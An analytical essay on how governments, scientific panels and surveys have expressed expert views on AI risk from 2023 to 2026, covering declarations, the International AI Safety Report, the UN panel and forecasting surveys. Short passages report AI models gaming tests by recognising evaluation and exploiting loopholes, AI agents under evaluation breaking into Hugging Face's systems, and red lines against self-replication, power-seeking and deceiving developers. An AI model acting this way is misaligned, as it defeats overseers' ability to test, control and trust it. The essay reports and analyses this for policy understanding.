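Between 2023 and 2026, governments signed several declarations on AI and helped choose the experts for two scientific panels. Governments can endorse a text for reasons that have little to do with how they read the evidence, because officials also have to consider their industries, their allies and what a signature might later oblige them to do.

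### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration. Britain had invited 30 nations. Mexico and New Zealand were not among the original 28, although New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The British government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They gave no probability or date and did not mention extinction. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular worries, along with problems of controlling AI. A government could therefore sign because it was worried about cyberattacks, even if it dismissed the risk of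 AI escaping human control.

The promises were even more flexible. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances". A country could keep its word whether it regulated AI companies heavily or hardly at all. This probably made it easier for rivals to sign, because none of them gave the others a say over its laws.

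The governments agreed on what worried them but left each other free to decide what to do about it. This was nearly the reverse of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which parties agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

The next day the UK government, as host, described the result more boldly. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the declaration a landmark agreement recognising "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) went further, reporting that the countries had all agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". But the signatories had attributed the potential for catastrophe to the most advanced models, not to AI in general, and had not written that humanity as a whole was in danger.

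### Two refusals in Paris

In February 2025, France hosted a summit with a much wider agenda. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China signed but the United States and Britain did not.

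At the summit, US vice-president JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle a growing industry. The British government gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. A spokesperson quoted in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* said Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder national security questions. Asked whether Britain was following the United States, the spokesperson claimed not to know the American position. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

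A declaration that satisfied both Britain and the United States would have been hard to write, because firmer language on governance might have won over Britain but would have led to more American objections.

The United States and Britain had both changed governments since Bletchley, so their refusals to sign are better evidence of a change in politics than of a change in what their scientists believed. The number of signatories had risen from 29 to 61, so anyone who only counted them would have concluded that the consensus was growing.

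### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on advanced AI, to be led by Yoshua Bengio. Britain commissioned him and provided the secretariat to run the process. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the report's procedures, the report is meant to summarise the scientific literature on what these systems can do and what risks they pose. It makes no policy recommendations.

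The 30 countries invited to Bletchley, the European Union and the United Nations (UN) could each nominate someone to an advisory panel. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, could later do so too. Some governments chose professors and others chose officials. The American nominee worked at the Department of Commerce and the Turkish one at the Ministry of Industry and Technology. According to *International AI Safety Report*, a UK government page about the panel, members advise Bengio on the content and also "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. Members who disagree with the draft may therefore have to promote findings they dispute.

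The panel comments on the text, but a separate group of researchers led by Bengio writes it and has full discretion over the content. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), excluded comments from companies to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel worked for Sony. Companies reviewed drafts of both later editions, and in 2026 they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers considered all the feedback and used it "where appropriate", by their own judgement.

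Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, the first full edition, carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any particular contributor, or even of its chair. Ninety-six experts worked on that edition. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who had questioned whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, was also an adviser. Having all four comment on a draft is a good way to find mistakes, but it does not mean that they agreed on the final version.

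### How the report records disagreement

Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach consensus within the panel on the interim report. They sent members a near-final draft and offered to note any remaining differences in a section of the report. Only one of the 32 members, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, has notes in that section. He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and could give the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He feared policymakers would take the report less seriously as a result.

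Seoighe also asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, the regulations that might help, and the use of human rights assessments before companies release a system. He called the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

The other 31 members may have been satisfied with the draft, or they may have had smaller objections that didn't seem worth publishing under their own names. Any who were officials may also have been reluctant to commit their governments. When people seldom use a right to dissent, their silence is hard to interpret, as with the medical panels that produced three minority reports in 36 years. Still, Seoighe's notes show, as a list of contributors could not, that at least one person inside the process thought the draft exaggerated the danger.

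The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 editions include no section for differing views.

| Edition | Experts involved | Comments from companies | Section for differing views | How the summary describes future progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 75 | Excluded | Yes, with two notes from one member | Some experts expect a slowdown, while others think extremely rapid progress possible or likely |
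| January 2025 | 96 | Included | None listed | Anything from slow to extremely rapid |
| February 2026 | Over 100 | Included | None listed | Could slow, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically |

As the last column of the table shows, the 2024 report described two camps of experts who expected different things. The summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead describes three plausible futures without attributing them to anyone.

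The 2024 wording showed that experts were divided, but a reader of the 2026 summary cannot tell whether experts disagree or are each unsure. Suppose ten experts each think a slowdown is as likely as not, or that five are sure of a slowdown and five are sure there won't be one. The average probability is 50% in both cases, and a writer could truthfully report that progress might slow or might not. But a minister should respond to them differently. If all ten experts are unsure, the minister needs a policy that works either way. If they are split, the minister could ask each camp what evidence would change its mind.

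The newer wording has advantages too. The 2026 edition draws on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which are more useful for planning than being told that "some experts" disagree with "other experts". The best summary would give the scenarios and the number of experts who favoured each.

The problem with the January 2025 edition was instead that AI advanced faster than a hundred people could agree on a text. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced much better test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note under his own name, so some of the most important information in the edition came from him and not from the group. He wrote that progress might stay fast or even speed up, and that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought was out of reach.

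The interim report concluded that experts had no consensus about how likely people were to lose control of AI or when it might happen. The 2026 report, which had more evidence to draw on, stated that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This is a reason to trust the tests less, but it doesn't show how many experts had changed their minds about the danger.

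In 2024 and 2025, the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". The page introducing the 2026 edition does not include that sentence, and the list of contributors describes the panel as providing "technical feedback only".

Seoighe's request for more on human rights also went largely unmet, because the 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks that arise from the most capable AI, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. To support this focus, they cited the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". They acknowledged that the declaration also covered human rights, fairness and privacy, but left those subjects to others, including a new UN panel. The declaration includes something for every government, so nearly every later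 author can find some support in it.

### The comparison with the IPCC

When the UK government published the report's guiding principles, it said they drew on best practice in bodies such as the IPCC. But governments have very different powers in the IPCC than in the report's process.

IPCC scientists write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without discussing each line (IPCC fact sheet, 2024). But governments and scientists meet to discuss and agree on every sentence of the summary, according to Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who analysed how these summaries change. The text generally grows during the process. Because the governments decide by consensus, a delegate who dislikes a sentence can hold it up until everyone agrees on the wording.

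| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Final say over the main text | The writers, under the chair | The lead authors |
| Final say over the summary | The writers, under the chair | Governments, sentence by sentence |
| Remaining scientific disagreement | Panel members could ask for a note in 2024 | Review editors must ensure that an annex describes it |

The IPCC's approval process is slow, and it lets countries that sell oil bargain over a summary of climate science. But it also makes governments share responsibility for the result. A minister whose delegation approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few activists. No government has approved the International AI Safety Report in this way, so any government can ignore it without contradicting itself.

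That independence also protected the report when American politics changed. An official from the US Commerce Department sat on the panel in 2025, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries that nominated members. It refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations" and lists 29 countries and three organisations. The report still came out, but if governments had needed to approve each sentence, the United States could have stayed and objected.

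AI reports could easily adopt the IPCC's rule about dissent without giving governments a veto. The IPCC's review editors are experts who did not write the chapter they check. According to the IPCC's description of authors' roles (2024), they must make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain, and they report in writing on the review. For the interim AI report, a member who disagreed had to ask for a note recording it. An editor whose job is to look for disagreement will probably find more of it than members would volunteer, especially those who would rather not seem difficult.

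Even the IPCC's rule has limits, as the missing ice-sheet figures in its fourth assessment show.

### Agreements among Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists can also reach agreements across borders without waiting for their governments. The Beijing and Venice meetings on "red lines" are part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together researchers from China and the West. The series began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Participants recommended that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which was far more specific than anything the governments agreed to.

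In Beijing the following March, the participants agreed on five things no AI system should do. It should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. It should not unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It also should not consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could do any of the other four.

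The participants did not need to agree on how likely any of this was, as with the conditional principles at Asilomar. Even so, the red lines are more demanding than the Bletchley text because an investigator could check whether at least some of them had been crossed, such as whether a model had copied itself without permission. What counts as "unduly" gaining power is open to argument.

The Singapore Consensus of 2025 required even less agreement about the danger. It sorted research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It argued that rivals could share some of this work without giving up a commercial or military advantage, much as competing aircraft manufacturers share safety information.

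These agreements suggest that Chinese and Western experts can cooperate when their governments find it difficult. However, some of the same people worked on both the agreements and the government-backed report. At least four of the eight Singapore planners had also worked on the report's January 2025 edition: Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang. Russell, Zhang and Andrew Yao have been senior advisers to the report and prominent participants in the dialogues. Anyone who cites the report, the red lines and the Singapore Consensus as the work of three separate groups of experts would count several people two or three times.

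### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from all regions. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, but they serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. States therefore influence who sits on the panel but do not edit its findings line by line. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it.

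Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need advice that takes account of political realities, but scientists must be free of political pressure for their advice to be credible. In his view, panels on climate and biodiversity show that balancing these needs well can lead to joint action, and that institutions lose their authority if they neglect that balance.

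The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. It covers seven broad subjects, including the economy, culture, and human rights and democracy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). These subjects are much closer to the range Seoighe had asked for than those in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the definition of AI on which the panel's 40 experts had agreed. The definition resembles earlier ones from the OECD and the European Union, but Salvaggio argued that the changes obscure the role of the people who design and train AI. In his view, this apparent attempt to be neutral had political consequences, because laws based on the definition might overlook who is responsible. He also quoted a passage from the panel's report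 that attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". The panel had therefore considered human responsibility, but that passage is a bullet point on page 38, and legislators are more likely to copy the definition.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first brief on a single subject, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

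The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control. This is a good way for a divided group to write about a real event, because sceptics and pessimists can agree on what the agents did, and that companies had neglected basic security, even if they expect different futures. The press release is less restrained in places, for example in its claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

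### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people joined, many of them by video. The first signatories, listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), were six countries, ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral) and four civil society groups (including Bengio's nonprofit LawZero). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

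The organisers had left the list open, so it soon changed. The next day's version, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and the civil society groups, leaving nine countries and nine companies.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris summit, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
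|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countries and blocs in total | 29 | 61 | 9 |

Britain's return fits the reasons it gave in 2025. The new text covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, which are the kind of security questions Britain had found missing. There are far fewer signatures than before, partly because the promises are more specific and partly because a video call with 50 people could not be expected to collect as many as a world summit.

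Companies that develop frontier models promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down the models under their control, even during training and internal use. They qualified their support for outside testing twice in one sentence, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

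The signatories described "three fundamental areas of consensus" from that day's discussions: clear regulation, quick practical results and rigorous standards for evaluating AI. The published versions differ slightly on the second area. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. Its absence from the Canadian version is odd, because checking whether others are keeping their promises is one of the hardest problems in any agreement between rivals.

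In a post that Stanciuc reproduces, Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken part, but the US government signed nothing. Macron may have meant everyone who signed, though a reader could easily conclude that the United States had joined.

OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies involved in the summer's break-in, both signed the Call, which includes plans for sharing warnings about serious "AI control incidents". Their recent experience of the break-in may have made these plans easier to agree on than forecasts about AI's future.

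Later authors have used these international texts mostly to justify what they study or to find topics, and less often as evidence of how large the risks are. The 2026 safety report relies on the Bletchley Declaration for its focus on frontier AI, and the Singapore planners drew on the 2025 safety report for research proposals. The signatories of the Paris Call credited several earlier efforts, including the safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul and a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026. They did not mention the Bletchley Declaration, the only one of the three declarations that both the United States and China had signed.

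## Surveys that put other questions to other experts, 2024 to 2026

AI Impacts asked authors at machine learning conferences for probabilities, and their median of 5% became the usual summary of expert opinion on extinction from AI. From 2024, other teams asked different questions, surveyed different experts, or did both, and their results look hard to reconcile. In one survey, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In another, the median national security specialist gave a one-in-three chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

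### The greatest worries of 3,718 researchers

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed people who had posted papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before a journal accepts them. The team identified 165,226 people with recent papers in four AI-related categories and emailed a random 99,516 of them. This pool was much broader than a list of conference authors because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects.

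O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argued that treating researchers as forecasters hid how varied and uncertain opinion in the field was. They instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 codes, giving some answers two or three codes. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%), while existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

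The 3.4% is a share of people and the 5% from AI Impacts is the probability a typical person gave, so the two results don't contradict each other. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of widespread AI fraud at 90%. If each names the danger they think most likely, nobody names extinction, although the median estimate is 5%. If the field were instead full of people like James Koppel, the pause-letter signatory for whom even a 1% chance of extinction was too high, the median could be 1% and everyone could still name extinction.

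The two results are still in some tension. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, far more than most people would expect from misinformation. A researcher who gives that estimate and writes "fake news" either doesn't rank dangers by expected deaths or doesn't quite believe the estimate. The UCL survey can't show which, but it is a reason to doubt that everyone who answers 5% has thought through what that estimate implies.

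Small percentages were normal in this survey because people could write anything. Only 4.5% named bias and 1.3% named damage to the environment. The 3.4% is no more proof that researchers dismiss extinction than the 4.5% is proof that they dismiss biased algorithms.

The figure also depends on how the team coded the answers, because three other codes cover worries that many people would put under the same heading.

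| Code | Share of answers | What the team's example describes |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | A rogue AI taking over, and human extinction |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | AI making high-stakes decisions without anyone knowing whether it serves human interests |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Artificial general intelligence |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans losing power as AI systems become more capable |

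Together, these codes cover between 4.0% of answers, if they overlapped as much as possible, and 10.4%, if no answer had more than one. The higher figure is almost the same as the share for malicious use. The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range, because few answers had more than one of a similar set of codes. O'Donovan's team reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and the separate shares for those four add up to 26.8%.

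Merging codes is also a choice. Some respondents who mentioned control may have meant an ordinary automated system that nobody supervises. Critics of the 3.4% figure can merge four codes, but its defenders can reply that the merged group for misuse is more than twice as large. A fair summary is that between 4% and 10% of these researchers worried most about advanced AI or the loss of human control over it, and many more worried about what people would do with AI.

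Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But the team had asked researchers only whether anything worried them more than existential risk, not whether they were concerned about it. Karanam later conceded that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group had written about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

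### Who answered the UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, which is consistent with counting everyone who started the survey. They cite a polling standard that lets surveyors count partly completed questionnaires.

| Stage | People | Share of those emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
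| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote down a worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

Katja Grace's figure of 4% for this survey fits the fourth row. So few people answered that responses from the rest could in principle have changed any of the results to almost anything. The team paid nobody to take part and offered the survey only in English. It assumed some self-selection, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical.

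Respondents' worries varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. Fifty-one per cent agreed that it was, and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The doubters were five times as likely to complain about hype. But the people who expected AGI were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

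When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% of respondents thought the benefits were greater or the two were balanced. Some of them may still expect great risks, because "balanced" fits people who expect a great deal of both as well as people who expect little of either. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard separated these two groups in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, published in 2025. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues quote their results, which also cover the public.

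| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Bao's team classed people as ambivalent if they saw both high risks and high benefits. Ambivalent people were the largest group among scientists, and were about twice as common there as among the public. An ambivalent scientist can sincerely sign both a letter about the dangers of AI and a letter about its promise. The response rate was about 8%, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the survey gives reason not to sort experts into worried and unworried camps.

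### Does concern come from knowing the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to explain why experts' views on AI risk differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included doctoral students, personal contacts on LinkedIn and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the study.

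Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But a campaigner could quote the first figure and a sceptic the second, and both would be describing the same experts accurately.

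Field identified two clusters of belief. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that the risks were overstated. Field called this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". The opposite outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control. The evidence for these clusters is a set of correlations between statements. These show that certain beliefs go together, but not that experts divide into two camps, because the same correlations could appear if views varied gradually from one outlook to the other.

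Field also tested how well people knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. The term means the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew this term, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

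Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This may be true of some people, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23. The square of that is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

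The safety researchers Field recruited knew the terms and were very worried, which would strengthen the correlation. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Answers from such a small group are poor evidence about safety researchers in general.

Ignorance of the arguments doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. Field's own experiment is a better test of that explanation. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents then rated the statements again, and their answers hardly changed. They had read for only a few minutes, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial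 collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their minds either.

### The 76% who doubted scaling

In Field's survey, 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. AAAI's survey for its 2025 panel report had a similar result. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the same survey, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

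The 76% in the AAAI survey is compatible with the 51% of UCL's respondents who thought AGI inevitable, because a researcher can doubt that current methods will produce AGI and still expect it to arrive through one that nobody has invented yet. Writers who cite the 76% as evidence that most experts doubt AGI will ever arrive have misread the AAAI question, which was about current methods.

Events since then have mostly contradicted the doubters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts from the previous 18 months. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd correctly predicted that four sources of progress would keep working: training larger models, rewarding models for successful answers, letting them reason for longer and giving them software to act as agents. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem,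 one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected this around 2054. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A member of the 76% could reply that solving mathematical problems is not general intelligence, which is true on any demanding definition. They could also argue that the newer methods go beyond scaling, but that reply is weaker because these methods were already current in early 2025, when Todd listed them. The doubters may still turn out to be right about AGI, but they gave their answer before most of this progress. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI had begun to speed up research.

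### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey that puts new questions to a panel of experts and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute plans to run the panel, known as LEAP, until 2028 and to score the forecasts as the answers become known.

LEAP's early members included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The policy specialists were the largest group of experts, so LEAP's "median expert" is a different kind of person from the median conference author AI Impacts surveyed.

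The kind of expert asked seems to matter less for forecasts than one might expect. The institute made 408 comparisons between kinds of expert in the first three surveys, and only 32, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in industry were not noticeably more excited. Experts disagreed a lot, but mostly within each profession.

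In April and May 2026, LEAP members forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined it as an affordable commercial system that does better than 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the headline result is a median forecast of 2050. But panellists gave that year on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. For a person who gave both median answers, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

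0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

This person's chance reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). The median expert's conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them gives a date of about 2057. This is a rough estimate, because the medians come from separate answers. A headline can easily drop the condition, which here would make the date about seven years earlier.

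Events soon overtook several of the panel's forecasts.

| Subject | When the panel answered | Experts' forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert | April and May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed |
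| AI helping substantially to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 2025 | 23% of experts expected AI to have all but mastered it by the end of 2030 | A score of 94% by September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a note that the programming score had already reached the median forecast for five years later. A reader replied that the test had only 15 hard problems at the time, so the model had solved five, two more than earlier models combined. Even so, the score took less than two months to reach the level the experts had forecast for 2030.

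Todd lists other forecasts that were too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had some interest in showing that others were too cautious. He also chose which questions to review. But he reported his own failures, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, and noted that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

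Experts, superforecasters and the public mostly erred in the same direction, so including more professions did not correct the error. Forecasters were better at judging how quickly AI would change the economy than how quickly it would improve on tests.

The institute asked panellists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an eight and agriculture a nine. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered, a different mix of respondents can't explain these rises, though it could explain changes between the AI Impacts surveys, which used new samples of researchers.

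### A vote mistaken for a probability

One of the panel's most prominent results turned out to be ambiguous. In 2025 the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

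But it had asked the panellists something else, namely what percentage of the panel would choose each future, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

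0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%.

Her answer to the survey would be 30%, although her probability is 25%. The institute would record the same answer for a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a confused panel to give "rapid" 30% of its votes.

The institute accepted the point and corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Its staff defended the question because a vote in 2030 can settle whose forecast was best, even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. That is a good reason to ask experts to predict the vote, but the institute could also have asked for a plain probability. At least one panellist admitted to misreading the question, and others probably did too, since it ran to more than three pages. The 23% therefore probably mixes predicted vote shares with probabilities,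 and correcting the report cannot separate them.

Critics also objected that the slow future, the slowest option panellists had, was already ambitious. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The institute replied that panellists only had to pick the best match. Given the progress of 2026, this objection matters less than the one about votes.

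Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) contains a similar complaint about a later LEAP survey, in which the institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment argued that the full report was more nuanced than the institute's blog post and that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Both disputes were about the summary of a result, which is what most people read and repeat.

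### Foreign-policy and security specialists

Two surveys in 2026 went to experts in government and international affairs. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports what foreign-policy experts told the Council on Foreign Relations about the world in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic regulators and courts would keep up with the technology. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

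Forty-six per cent of the experts expected a few actors to keep the ability to build the most advanced AI, and 54% expected that ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Brandt and Segal trace the split to the technical question of whether better AI will keep requiring ever more data and computing power. Specialists in diplomacy have no special knowledge of that question. Their views on whether governments can agree on rules deserve more weight, and they also agreed most on that subject.

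Brandt and Segal conclude that the experts were "nearly unanimous that no one is steering", which is stronger than the figures they quote. An expert who expects fragmentation into several rival sets of rules may still think that each government is steering in its own direction. Their article gives the number of experts but not how the council chose them, how many declined or who paid for the work, so readers can't tell how well the answers represent foreign-policy experts in general.

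*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports its methods much more openly. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, invited 350 people between April and July 2026, and 111 completed its survey, a response rate of 32%. IST found them through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and offered each $150. Eighty-seven per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

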